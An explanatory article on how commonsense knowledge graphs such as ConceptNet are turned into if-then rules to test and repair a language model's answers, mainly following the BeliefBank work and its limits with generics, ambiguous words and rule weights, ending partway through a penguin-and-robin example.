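# Using commonsense knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet to test and repair language-model beliefs

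## Commonsense knowledge graphs and what counts as a model's belief

A commonsense knowledge graph is a database of general facts that nearly everyone knows, such as that dogs have tails or that a wheel is part of a car. Researchers use these graphs to find contradictions among a language model's answers, correct the answers and, in some work, retrain the model. The central example is BeliefBank, a dataset and system from 2021 that uses if-then rules derived from a small part of one such graph, ConceptNet.

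Suppose a model says that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet. At least one of the three answers must be wrong. A tester can detect this without an answer key about sparrows by using the general statement "if X is a bird, X has feet", which also works for eagles, penguins and any other bird. The contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. The model could be wrong about the feet, but as far as the logic goes, it could equally be wrong about sparrows being birds.

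It is better to take the general statement from outside the model. In the sparrow case the model happened to supply it, but a model that also denied that birds have feet would not contradict itself, and its mistake about sparrows would go undetected. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) considered asking the model for its own rules ("Do dogs have tails?"), which they expected to save manual work at the risk of extra noise. In their experiments, they took the rules from elsewhere.

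Those experiments found real contradictions like the sparrow example. The question-answering model tested, Macaw, answered that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. It answered that a swallow has gills after answering that a swallow is not a fish. Open-ended questions can expose the same weakness. Kassner and colleagues print an exchange in which a model called oxygen colourless, then blue, then green when the question referred to it as "the gas plants produce". Macaw is long out of date, so these errors are evidence about the models of 2021, not current ones.

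### ConceptNet

ConceptNet's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, traces the graph back to Open Mind Common Sense, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 1999. Speer (2020), in *ConceptNet in Context*, names Catherine Havasi, Push Singh and Thomas Lin among its creators and gives their motivating example, in which a person types "my cat is sick" into a search engine and the computer should work out that the person wants a nearby vet. To teach computers such things, the project asked volunteers to write down what everybody knows in ordinary language, so that people with no training in logic could take part. More than 16,000 people had contributed over 700,000 English facts by 2009, according to *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025). Hugo Liu first turned the collection into a graph, called ConceptNet.

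ConceptNet has since taken in much more material. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) lists the volunteers' facts alongside entries from Wiktionary (the collaborative online dictionary), answers from online games designed to collect common knowledge, a Japanese dictionary, a subset of facts from Wikipedia's infoboxes, and two expert-built resources, WordNet and OpenCyc. Together they contained over 21 million edges (links between two concepts) and over 8 million nodes (the concepts), with about 1.5 million of the nodes in English.

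The part of ConceptNet that resembles common sense is far smaller than these totals suggest. Wiktionary alone supplied 18.1 million edges, roughly six in every seven, and much of what it adds is vocabulary in many languages. In *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*, Shen and Kejriwal (2020) drew a random sample of 4 million edges from version 5.7. More than a million of them only link two terms as related in some way, and just 2,146, about one in 1,900, describe what something is capable of doing. They also report 0.833 distinct concepts per edge, which means that an average concept appears in only two or three edges. A tester can therefore expect plenty of material on some concepts, such as dogs, and very little on most others.

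The latest numbered release appears to be version 5.8, from May 2020. In April 2021 the lead developer, Speer (2021), announced on the *ConceptNet blog* a departure from Luminoso, which had been hosting the site, and promised that ConceptNet would continue at a new address. An undated page by Havasi, *ConceptNet*, names a current team but no newer version. ConceptNet therefore looks more like a finished resource than a maintained one, though people still use it. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), for example, relies on version 5.7. The older version may simply have been easier to obtain, since Basaldúa (2021), in *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8*, found that the ready-made download was still 5.7 when the website had moved to 5.8.

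For facts about tails and feet, a graph from 2020 is hardly worse than a new one. The freeze matters more for mistakes, because they now stay in the graph unless each user removes them. The graph also has no obvious successor. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) says that large commonsense knowledge bases are still lacking, and that people who program robots, for example, build this knowledge from scratch for each project.

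### Triples and relations

ConceptNet stores each fact as a triple of two concepts joined by a named relation, and gives each triple a weight. Speer and colleagues write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). Order matters for most relations, since (tail, HasA, dog) would be false. The concepts are ordinary words and phrases, often with no indication of which meaning the contributor intended, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the dog's leash can share a node. Version 5.7 added word-sense labels where a source distinguished the senses, but Speer says much of the data still consists of ambiguous words.

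ConceptNet's relations come from a closed list. Version 5.5 had a core of 36, and Shen and Kejriwal count 49 in version 5.7, including some imported from Wikipedia data and a few negative ones. Kassner and colleagues used only six. The triples below illustrate them.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | is a kind of | (dog, IsA, mammal) |
| HasA | has as a part or feature | (dog, HasA, tail) |
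| MadeOf | consists of | (window, MadeOf, glass) |
| PartOf | belongs to a larger whole | (wheel, PartOf, car) |
| HasProperty | has the quality of being | (ice, HasProperty, cold) |
| CapableOf | can do | (dog, CapableOf, bark) |

All six describe the thing itself, and a tester can turn any of them into a yes-or-no question about a particular example, such as "Is a poodle a mammal?" or "Does a poodle have a tail?" Many other relations are poorly suited to this. RelatedTo, for instance, may link "dog" to "leash", but nothing definite follows about poodles. That is probably why the six are a good source of rules, although Kassner and colleagues do not give their reasons. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) also uses five of the six (all but CapableOf), but to gather related concepts, not to test answers.

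ConceptNet is still limited as a test because it consists almost entirely of positive facts. In Shen and Kejriwal's sample of 4 million edges, only 44 were for properties that something lacks and only 72 for things that it cannot do. Positive facts are enough to detect the error when a model answers that sparrows have no feet, but they help little when it answers that a pine is a vertebrate, because hardly anyone would think to record that pines are not vertebrates.

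Researchers use classifications for errors of that sort. WordNet is a dictionary-like database that lexicographers at Princeton University built by hand. It groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, so that "mammal" and "bird" both stand directly under "vertebrate". Kassner and colleagues assumed that categories directly under the same parent share no members, and took exclusivity rules from the hierarchies of both WordNet and ConceptNet. Bommarito (2025) notes in *OpenGloss* that Princeton last released a version of WordNet in 2011.

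ConceptNet is easier to use for testing language models than Cyc, a project that began in 1984, although Cyc's staff write common-sense rules directly in formal logic. Cyc is proprietary, whereas anyone may download ConceptNet, and a simple template can turn ConceptNet's short English phrases into questions for a language model.

### How much of it people have checked

Volunteers typed in many of ConceptNet's facts, game players produced others as they played, and software extracted the largest share from Wiktionary. Writers sometimes call graphs of this kind hand-curated or expert-curated, which is too generous for ConceptNet as a whole. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* recommends such graphs as the work of experts, but the ConceptNet data it used still had to be cleaned by deleting duplicates and any phrase of more than three words.

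The developers did some curating. For ConceptNet 5.8, Speer extended a set of automatic filters and a list of manually excluded edges, mainly to remove offensive and obsolete word associations. Speer reviewed many of the affected words, but not all, and could properly check only the English ones.

Kassner and colleagues later did closer checking on a much smaller scale. They selected triples about 121 common concepts, turned them into rules, and filtered the rules by hand for factual correctness. This left 1,836 rules that go from a concept to a property or a broader class, fewer than one for every ten thousand of ConceptNet's 21 million edges. When a paper describes its rules as hand-checked, that applies only to a selection like this one and is not evidence that the rest of ConceptNet is correct.

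### What a model believes

Kassner and colleagues define a model's belief as a sentence, a label (true or false), and a strength between 0 and 1, such as ("A poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). To obtain a belief, they ask the model a question, make it choose between "yes" and "no", and record its confidence in that choice as the strength. A false label counts as belief in the sentence's negation, so a model that answers "no" to "Is a poodle a bird?" believes that a poodle is not a bird.

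The definition has no label for "don't know", so a model that has learned nothing about some rare animal still ends up with beliefs about it, perhaps weak ones. A single answer also doesn't show whether the model would respond the same way to a different wording. Kassner and colleagues say they would expect a believer to respond the same way across wordings and to answer correctly about what follows from the belief. Rules drawn from a knowledge graph test only the second expectation.

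Whether answers of this kind show belief in the ordinary sense is disputed. On one view, belief is a pattern of behaviour, so a system that reliably answers and draws conclusions as if eagles were birds believes that eagles are birds. Kassner and colleagues cautiously lean this way, writing that a system can be said to "(appear to)" believe something. Sceptics reply that a language model learns to produce likely text, so its "yes" may reflect only which words tend to occur together. They add that a real belief should not vanish when the wording around the question changes. BeliefBank reports a case that supports them. When the false sentence "A poodle is not a mammal" preceded the question, Macaw changed its answer on whether a poodle is a dog. Leading questions sway people too, but not usually on facts this simple. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case for the raw models of 2021, and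 Kassner and colleagues partly concede the point by ascribing beliefs to a larger system that stores and revises the answers, not to Macaw alone. The method does not depend on who is right, because a rule applies to a set of answers whatever produced them. From here on, "belief" means only the answer and its confidence.

### Consistency and accuracy

A set of beliefs can be consistent without being true. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, while accuracy is the agreement of the answers with the facts. Imagine a model that gives these four answers about the swallow:

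| Statement | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A swallow is a fish | true | false |
| A swallow has gills | true | false |
| A swallow is a bird | false | true |
| A swallow has wings | false | true |

The model's answers about the swallow break none of these three rules: fish have gills, birds have wings, and nothing is both a fish and a bird. The answers are perfectly consistent because they all treat the swallow as a fish, but every one of them is wrong.

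If the model then corrects only its answer about gills, one answer in four is right, so accuracy has gone up. But consistency has gone down, because the model still says that a swallow is a fish and that fish have gills, while now saying that a swallow has no gills.

Researchers nevertheless hope that making answers more consistent will also make them more accurate, which is reasonable when most of the answers are already right. Macaw believed that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. The first two beliefs support each other and conflict with the third, so the smallest change that removes the contradiction is also the correct one. In the imaginary swallow example, the errors support each other, so general rules about fish or birds can't correct them. The model will stay wrong until someone tells it what a swallow is.

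## How a triple becomes an if-then rule

The triple (dog, HasA, tail) is about dogs in general. To apply it to a model's answers about poodles, a tester needs to restate it as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail," which covers every kind of dog. Kassner and colleagues produced such rules with a short procedure that a program can mostly carry out, but people had to use their judgement to choose the concepts and check the finished rules.

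### Choosing the concepts

They began with 121 general concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog". Each had to occur more than 100 times in ConceptNet, where the average concept appears in only a handful of edges, so a chosen concept was likely to have enough triples to be worth converting. The 121 concepts yielded about 15 usable rules each.

They also left out plurals, obscure concepts and seriously ambiguous words. Their example is "bat", since rules that start "if X is a bat" would mix facts about the animal with facts about the sports equipment.

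The paper doesn't define "obscure" or say how much ambiguity is too much, so anyone repeating the work would probably end up with a different list. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early draft that the BeliefBank paper replaced, describes the criteria in the same words but reports a different number of concepts, 176.

Some of the rules are not about living things, although all the entities in the test are animals and plants. *MemoryBank*, a Stanford student project by Li, Wang and Mudel that used the BeliefBank data, quotes a rule that if something is art, it is not a company. This rule helps test answers about poodles only if the model has already answered that a poodle is art, but such mistakes do happen. Macaw, for example, answered that a poodle is a bathroom.

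### From the triple to the rule

For each concept, Kassner and colleagues collected all the ConceptNet triples that used one of their six relations. They turned each triple into an English sentence using a simple template for its relation, so (dog, HasA, tail) became "a dog has a tail".

The next step turns the sentence "a dog has a tail" into a rule that can be applied to anything. It replaces "a dog" with the variable X and adds the condition "X is a dog", which gives "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The other relations work the same way. (dog, CapableOf, bark) becomes "if X is a dog, X can bark", and (wheel, PartOf, car) becomes "if X is a wheel, X is part of a car".

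The wheel rule is false, since bicycles have wheels too, but a program that only fills in templates can't detect this. Kassner and colleagues therefore checked the rules by hand and removed the factually wrong ones. Their examples of the finished rules include the tail rule, even though some dogs have no tail. They treat their rules as "soft", meaning that a rule can stay in the set without holding for every entity.

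The table follows the triple through the whole conversion.

| Stage | Form |
|---|---|
| ConceptNet triple | (dog, HasA, tail) |
| English sentence | A dog has a tail. |
| Rule | If X is a dog, X has a tail. |
| Logical formula | ∀x (Dog(x) → HasTail(x)) |
| Grounded rule | If a poodle is a dog, a poodle has a tail. |

The formula reads "for every x, if x is a dog, then x has a tail". Dog and HasTail are predicates, descriptions that are either true or false of a given thing. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) write the BeliefBank rules in this notation in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*.

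A grounded rule replaces the variable with a particular entity, as in "if a poodle is a dog, then a poodle has a tail". It connects two plain sentences, and a tester can put each to a model as a yes-or-no question. Of the four possible pairs of answers, only "yes" to being a dog and "no" to having a tail breaks the rule. If the model answers that a poodle is not a dog, the rule doesn't apply, whatever the model answers about the tail. In logic, a rule that doesn't apply still counts as true, so the grounded rule is equivalent to "a poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail".

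Grounding turns a small list of rules into a large test. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) grounded 2,224 general BeliefBank rules for 85 animals and plants, producing 169,913 grounded rules, or about 2,000 for each entity. It kept a grounded rule only if the dataset had a truth label for its condition or its conclusion, and roughly nine in ten met that requirement. Once someone has checked a general rule, they can apply it to another animal without checking the rule again.

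The English wording needs care because the model is given the question, not the triple. Templates can produce strange questions, such as "Is a daffodil a mortal?", which Calanzone and colleagues cite, and "Is a peony an Africa?", which Li and colleagues report from templates they wrote themselves. If a model answers "yes" to the second question, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a false belief about peonies or the garbled wording. Two teams that use the same rules with different templates can also get different answers from the same model.

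Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, used a different method to make rules from ConceptNet. They joined two triples about the same concept, which gave them 1,227 rules about six concepts, including "dog", "car" and "boat". One of these rules goes from (dog, IsA, mammal) to (dog, CapableOf, mother of a puppy). The rule holds as long as both triples are true, but its condition has little to do with its conclusion. If X replaced "dog" in both triples, the rule would imply that a cat can be the mother of a puppy, because a cat is also a mammal. The BeliefBank conversion avoids this problem because the condition always names the concept that the property belongs to.

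### Backward rules

The rules described so far are forward rules, which run from a concept to a property or a broader class. With forward rules alone, any contradiction is too easy to resolve.

Suppose a model answers that a poodle is a dog but can't bark. This breaks the forward rule that dogs can bark. A program that repairs the answers could correctly change the one about barking. But it could also remove the contradiction by changing the answer about being a dog, and then no other rule about dogs would apply to the poodle either. In the extreme case, a set of answers that are all "no" breaks no forward rules, because none of the rules' conditions are true.

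Kassner and colleagues added backward rules to make this way out less attractive. The backward rule for tails is "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or X is a cat, or ...", with a list of everything that has a tail. As a formula:

∀x (HasTail(x) → Dog(x) ∨ Cat(x) ∨ ...)

where ∨ means "or". In the poodle example, the program can no longer deny that the poodle is a dog and leave the tail alone. It would also have to make the poodle a cat or something else on the list, or deny the tail, or accept the penalty for breaking the backward rule. Correcting the answer about barking now looks better by comparison.

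According to the paper, backward rules discourage the trivial solution in which everything is false. They don't rule it out, because the backward rule about tails doesn't apply if a poodle has no tail. A model that answers "no" to everything therefore satisfies the backward rules as well as the forward ones. BeliefBank prevents this outcome by also penalizing the repair program for overriding the model's own answers. Backward rules help because, to reject the belief that a poodle is a dog, the program may also have to reject the beliefs that it has a tail and several other properties, and the model was probably confident about some of those.

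Backward rules are weaker than forward rules, partly because their conclusions are less definite. Knowing that something has a tail narrows down what it is but doesn't identify it. The list of alternatives is also unlikely to be complete, since even comets have tails. The early draft had a cruder backward rule, "if X has a tail, X is a dog", which is false for cats. Listing alternatives with "or" is a clear improvement, but a longer list also makes the rule easier to satisfy with a wrong answer.

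### Exclusivity rules

An exclusivity rule is needed to detect the error when a model answers that a swallow is both a bird and a fish, because forward and backward rules cannot. The rule assumes that siblings in the hierarchy (concepts directly under the same broader one) share no members. Kassner and colleagues call this an approximation.

Each pair of siblings gives two rules:

- If X is a bird, X is not a fish.
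- If X is a fish, X is not a bird.

The two rules are logically equivalent, since both mean that nothing is both a bird and a fish. Writing both still affects the consistency score, because the score counts only rules whose condition the model believes. If the model answers that a swallow is a fish and not a bird, the rule that starts from "bird" doesn't apply, but the rule that starts from "fish" does, and the model gets credit for satisfying it. With only one rule, the score would depend on which class happened to come first.

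The early draft counted 8,599 exclusivities because it treated any two of its concepts as exclusive if they were in different branches of the hierarchy, at any level. The final version has 388 exclusive pairs. Many of the removed rules were probably redundant. If forward rules make every cat a mammal, and an exclusivity rule separates mammals from birds, there is little need for another rule that no cat is a bird. The smaller set also relies less often on the assumption that concepts in different branches never apply to the same thing.

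### How many rules there are

Kassner and colleagues report 2,612 rules, of which 1,836 are forward rules and 776 (2 × 388) are exclusivity rules. This total leaves out the backward rules, which the paper describes but doesn't count.

Later papers give other totals for the same resource. Mitchell and colleagues report 4,060 rules, while both papers by Calanzone and colleagues report 2,224. None of them explains the difference. The numbers do fit a simple explanation, in which the teams counted the same material in different ways:

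| Paper | Total | A sum that gives this total |
|---|---|---|
| Kassner and colleagues | 2,612 | 1,836 forward + 776 exclusivity |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4,060 | 1,836 forward + 1,836 backward + 388 exclusivity pairs |
| Calanzone and colleagues | 2,224 | 1,836 forward + 388 exclusivity pairs |

Only the sum for 2,612 comes from the paper itself. The other two are guesses from arithmetic, although both match exactly, which would be quite a coincidence if they were wrong. The guess for 2,224 has some further support, because Calanzone and colleagues give an example of a negative rule, that if an albatross is an animal, it is not a virus, as we would expect if their total includes exclusivity rules.

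The guess for 4,060 requires one backward rule for each forward rule, but the BeliefBank paper describes backward rules that each list many concepts. In that case there should be only one backward rule per property, and so fewer than 1,836 backward rules. Mitchell and colleagues, however, describe every rule as a link between two predicates, so a rule could not contain a list. The dataset may store "tail to dog" and "tail to cat" as separate links, which the BeliefBank program joined with "or" when it ran. That would reconcile the two descriptions, but it is a conjecture.

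A consistency score depends on which rules are in the set, which matters when comparing scores between papers. If a tester counted "if X has a tail, X is a dog" as a rule, a model would lose points for correctly answering that a cat has a tail and is not a dog.

### How much each rule weighs

Every rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. BeliefBank's notation allows each rule to have its own weight, and the paper illustrates this with 0.8 for the tail rule and 1.0 for the rule about birds and fish. The experiments used only two weights, one for all the forward and exclusivity rules and another for all the backward rules.

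Kassner and colleagues set the two weights by grid search, trying combinations of values and keeping the one with the highest F1, a score that here reflects how well the system picks out the true statements. To score each combination, they ran the repair program on Macaw's answers to 1,072 facts with known truth labels, all about seven entities kept out of the main test. They tuned another number on the same kind of held-out data to scale Macaw's confidence in its answers against the rules. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter, because doubling every penalty would not change which set of answers has the lowest total penalty.

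The paper doesn't give the selected values. In a student report, Li and colleagues say that the weights in BeliefBank are either 0.7 or 0.3. The forward and exclusivity rules presumably have a weight of 0.7 and the backward rules 0.3, but a student report is weak evidence for this.

A weight found in this way is the value that worked best with Macaw's confidence scores, not the probability that a rule is true. A model with higher or lower confidence scores would probably need different weights. Kassner and colleagues write that the system has no training data and no access to labels besides the rules. This is true of the main test, but the search used 1,072 labelled facts to choose the settings. Because there are so few settings, there is little risk of overfitting to those facts.

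The early draft gave each rule its own weight. Three crowdworkers rated whether each rule held always (4), usually (3), sometimes (2), rarely (1) or never (0). The team averaged their scores, then calibrated the averages to the model's confidences. The draft's 12,147 rules required more than 36,000 judgements. The final paper drops the individual weights and gives no reason. Cost may have been one, or the weights may not have improved the results enough to be worth keeping.

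Shared weights leave out information that the crowdworkers could have supplied. Dogs are always mammals and only usually have tails, but breaking either rule carries the same penalty. When a repair program has to break one of the two, the weights provide no basis for choosing the tail rule.

Backward rules can still cause errors when their weights are low, because penalties add up. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the repair program changed the answer to make a rat a cat. Kassner and colleagues traced the mistake to other answers, such as that rats have tails and catch mice, each of which weakly suggested a cat. Together they outweighed the much stronger exclusivity rule. If the weights really were 0.3 for backward rules and 0.7 for exclusivity rules, three backward rules would have outweighed one exclusivity rule, before counting the model's confidence in its answers.

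## Why a true triple can give a false rule

A dog without a tail refutes the rule "for every X, if X is a dog, X has a tail", but not the triple's general claim that dogs have tails. Converting the triple into the rule adds the premise that whatever holds of dogs in general holds of every dog.

Of the six relations that Kassner and colleagues used, ConceptNet's documentation, *Relations*, defines only IsA as applying to every A ("every A is a B"). It defines CapableOf as something that A "can typically do", and its definitions of HasA, PartOf, MadeOf and HasProperty don't specify how many members of A the fact applies to. Its example of MadeOf is a bottle made of plastic, but the rule "if X is a bottle, X is made of plastic" is false for glass bottles.

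Some volunteers typed in a quantity, but it wrongly became part of the triple's subject. One triple in ConceptNet's *Edge list* links "most people" by HasA to "money in their wallet". A template would turn this into "if X is most people, X has money in their wallet".

### Generics

Linguists and philosophers call general statements that tolerate exceptions generics. In the standard notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains, "ravens are black" becomes

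Gen x [Raven(x)] [Black(x)]

where Gen is an unspoken operator that connects being a raven with being black. The corresponding rule is ∀x (Raven(x) → Black(x)). Making a rule therefore means replacing Gen with "every", and the two are not equivalent, since an albino raven makes only the rule false.

How badly the rule fails depends on the generic. All three statements in this table are true as generics, and a volunteer could reasonably have entered any of them.

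| Generic | Members that fit | Rule | Exceptions to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have tails | most dogs | If X is a dog, X has a tail. | a few dogs |
| Lions have manes | adult males | If X is a lion, X has a mane. | all lionesses and cubs |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | few mosquitoes | If X is a mosquito, X carries malaria. | nearly every mosquito |

If the rules are read as "usually" instead of "always", the first holds but the other two still fail. A true generic can also give a less reliable rule than a false one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% of books are. The rule "if X is a book, X is a paperback", which comes from the false generic, would therefore be right far more often than the rule about ticks.

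Danger may partly explain why a true triple can give a false rule. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) draw on the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's work to group rare but dangerous properties, such as sharks attacking swimmers, with properties that people see as inherent to a kind, such as birds flying. A warning about sharks is useful even if hardly any shark has ever bitten anyone, but it makes a poor rule about sharks in general.

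Some theorists reply that such generics are implicitly about a smaller group, so that "lions have manes" means that male lions do. If so, the rule could be repaired by naming the smaller group. But the same move would make "ducks are female" true, by restricting it to female ducks, and nobody accepts that sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an experiment by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg in which people were more likely to judge that an arbitrary duck lays eggs than that it is female. Only female ducks lay eggs, so this pattern of judgments is mistaken, and it suggests that people don't have the smaller group in mind. Other experiments give the theory some support. Whether or not the theory is right, (lion, HasA, mane) doesn't mention males, so someone would have to add that restriction.

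In BeliefBank, X stands for a kind, such as a poodle or a swallow, and not an individual animal. The damaging exceptions in a dataset like this are therefore whole kinds that lack the property. "A poodle has a tail" is itself a generic, and one tailless poodle doesn't make it false. For the same reason, the lion rule causes less trouble than it appears to in the table, because "an Asiatic lion has a mane" is as true as "lions have manes". The mosquito rule still fails, since only mosquitoes of the genus *Anopheles* transmit human malaria. So does "if X is a cat, X has a tail" when X is a Manx cat, a breed known for having no tail.

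ConceptNet's weights don't measure how often a statement holds. ConceptNet credits 17 contributors for the statement that a dog can guard your house and gives it a weight of 10.39, compared with 7.75 for the statement that a rose is a flower. Yet every rose is a flower, but many dogs would be useless as guards. A high weight is a sign that the sources support a statement, and they can strongly support a generic statement that has many exceptions.

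### Words with several meanings

A triple can also be true for one sense of a word but give a false rule when applied to another. ConceptNet's *en bat* lists "flying", "mammal", "baseball" and "wooden" among the terms related to "bat". ConceptNet's *en bat (n)*, which covers only the noun, lists a bat as a type of placental mammal, a type of weapon and a type of fatty tissue. The last presumably refers to brown adipose tissue, which biologists abbreviate to BAT. Each of these triples is true for some sense of "bat", but applying them as rules to every sense would imply that a vampire bat is a weapon and a cricket bat is a mammal.

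Nodes with sense labels reduce the problem. ConceptNet takes separate nodes for bat the animal and bat the club from a multilingual version of WordNet. The first synonyms listed for *en bat (n, animal)* are all names for the animal. But *en bat (n, artifact)*, the node for the club, still contains an error in matching senses, because its synonyms include the French *chauve-souris*, which means the flying animal.

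Kassner and colleagues left "bat" out of their 121 concepts, which keeps its ambiguity out of the rules' conditions, but the entity can still be ambiguous. "A swallow" can be a bird or a gulp, and a model that answers "no" to "Is a swallow a bird?" could in principle be answering about the gulp. Kassner and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to Macaw. They suggest that reminding it that a swallow has wings may have improved its other answers partly by indicating that the question was about the bird.

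Property words are ambiguous too. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *bat* analyses ConceptNet's statement that bats fly. Its related properties include "fly at night" and "catch fly ball", which is something baseball players do. A program that compares phrases by similarity may not separate the two meanings of "fly".

### Can, usually does and sometimes does

CapableOf is the least precise of the six relations because of the word "can". Nearly any dog can bark. Some dogs guard a house well, usually those with the right size and temperament. Marking territory, which ConceptNet also lists under CapableOf for dogs, is more a habit than an ability. The template gives all three the same form, "if X is a dog, X can ...".

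Suppose a tester asks a model whether a poodle can guard a house. "Yes" is reasonable because a poodle can bark at a burglar, and "no" is reasonable if the question is whether poodles make good guard dogs. A model that answers "no" has broken the rule that any dog can guard a house, but it has not clearly made a mistake. It would clearly be mistaken if it denied that a poodle can bark.

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics score the statement that bats fly on four separate scales: plausible, typical, remarkable and salient. A statement needs to be typical to support a general rule. Flight is typical of bats, and it is also remarkable because no other mammal truly flies. Dogs can detect some diseases by smell, which is remarkable but not something they typically do. A volunteer asked what dogs can do might well mention it, and the resulting CapableOf triple would look the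 same as the one for barking.

### Chains of true triples

Programs often combine triples that share a concept. For example, the triples "a plane is a machine" and "a plane is used for travel" form a path from "machine" through "plane" to "travel". Such a path is misleading if the shared word has a different meaning in each triple. A plane is also a carpenter's tool, so ConceptNet contains an equally short path from "edge tool" to "travel".

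Hayashi (2022), in *Towards the Detection of a Semantic Gap*, measured how often this happens for words with several meanings. Hayashi took words from a list of English homographs, added others known to be ambiguous, and collected pairs of adjacent ConceptNet 5.7 triples that share one of these words. The sample left out vague relations, such as RelatedTo, and relations that are only about words. A native English speaker labelled 3,000 pairs by whether the shared word kept its meaning, and Hayashi then adjusted the labels. Closely connected meanings counted as the same, such as "school" as a building and "school" as an institution.

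Only 1,313 of the 3,000 pairs, or 44%, passed. Of the 1,687 others, 262 failed because they contained an invalid triple. Without those, the share that passed would be 48%. These figures don't support Hayashi's conclusion that an arbitrarily selected path in ConceptNet may be dangerous to follow, because Hayashi picked the 255 shared words for being ambiguous. They had 10.5 WordNet meanings each on average. A larger share of randomly sampled paths would probably pass. The result is still a fair warning about words like "plane", which are hard to screen out automatically. Hayashi's best classifier, built on the language model BERT, reached an F1 of only 0.70 averaged over the two labels.

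A conclusion can pass this test and still be false. The path from "machine" through "plane" to "travel" passes, since "plane" means the aircraft in both triples. But it doesn't follow that machines are for travel, since a toaster is a machine and isn't for travel. Properties of a class don't generally apply to a broader class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tigers, which are striped, and animals, which in general are not.

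Passing properties downward, as BeliefBank's rules do, is more reliable but can also fail. All penguins are birds, and suppose that 95% of birds can fly. No penguins can fly, which is consistent with both premises as long as penguins make up no more than 5% of birds. Two true premises guarantee the conclusion when the rule is strict, but when the rule is a generic such as "birds can fly", the conclusion can be false of every member of the narrower class.

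BeliefBank depends on such chains for its answer key. Kassner and colleagues labelled some facts about each entity by hand and derived others by following the rules. They call the derived labels "silver" because soft rules may not hold for every entity. An exception they missed early in a chain could therefore put several wrong labels into the answer key.

### Siblings that overlap

Exclusivity rules assume that sibling categories share no members. This holds for birds and fish, but "pet" and "predator" are also both kinds of animal, and a cat is both. If a hierarchy makes them siblings under "animal", the procedure generates the rule "if X is a pet, X is not a predator", and a model that describes cats correctly will break it.

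"Bird" and "fish" are biological classes, while "pet" and "predator" describe an animal's relation to people and how it feeds. An animal can have only one place in a biological classification but any number of roles. ConceptNet mixes the two kinds of class. Its entry *en bat (n)* lists the bat under both "nocturnal animal" and "placental mammal", so a rule that no animal can be both would be false of bats.

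A program could look for concepts that fall under both siblings and drop the exclusivity rule if it finds any. This would remove the false rule that no nocturnal animal is a placental mammal, but ambiguous words would cause errors. "Bat" falls under both "animal" and "weapon", so the program would drop the correct rule that no animal is a weapon. It would also miss any overlap that nobody had recorded.

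Another option is to use exclusions that the sources state directly. In ConceptNet, the relation for this is DistinctFrom. ConceptNet's *Relations* defines it to mean that something that is A is not B, and gives pairs such as August and September. Some of the examples don't meet this definition. Red and blue are listed as a pair, for instance, but a flag can be both.

### What the albatross rule does to a penguin

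Calanzone and colleagues retrain a model to obey rules, rather than only testing its answers against them, and hope that it will apply what it learns to things the rules never mention. One of their examples is the rule "if an albatross is a bird, an albatross can fly". Because a language model treats albatrosses and cockerels as similar, they expect the retrained model to "correctly infer" that a cockerel can fly too.

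A cockerel, or young rooster, can flutter over a fence but is a poor example of a flying bird. A penguin is a worse one because it cannot fly at all, yet it is a seabird like the albatross, and albatrosses and petrels are its closest living relatives. If we infer that cockerels can fly because they are similar to albatrosses, we should infer the same about penguins. The original rule is true, but the error comes from generalizing it, and the rule contains no information about how far it can be generalized.

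Because the model was trained on a great deal of text about penguins, a rule about albatrosses may often not make it forget what it learned, but this needs testing. One of the tests in the same paper could not have revealed the problem. Calanzone and colleagues tested whether properties of a class carry over to its subclasses, using 432 subclasses of concepts such as "dog" and "car", but they included only facts that the subclass shares with its parent. A model that passed down every property without exception would have lost nothing on those facts. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct rules, and that incorrect ones can make the model less consistent and less fluent. They add that most knowledge bases are well curated, but ordinary curation wouldn't remove "birds can fly", because it is true as a generic.

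The penguin exception also makes consistency scores misleading, even if nobody retrains the model. A model that correctly answers that a penguin is a bird and can't fly violates the general rule that birds can fly. Its consistency score falls because the rule has no exception for penguins.

### Why a weight is not enough

The usual reply is that the rules are soft, so a model's strong belief that penguins can't fly can outweigh the rule that birds can. This is an advantage over strict logic, but BeliefBank gives "birds can fly" the same weight as "birds have feathers", which has practically no exceptions.

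Giving each rule its own weight would help with that, but not with the penguin. A model might answer that penguins and robins are both birds, with confidence 0.95, and that neither can fly, with confidence 0.6. A repair program can either break the rule and incur the rule's penalty, or override one of the model's answers and incur a penalty equal to the model's confidence in that answer. It takes the option with the smaller penalty.

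| Weight of "birds can fly" | Penguin | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | changes the answer to "can fly" (wrong) | changes the answer to "can fly" (right) |
| 0.5 | keeps "can't fly" (right) | keeps "can't fly" (wrong) |

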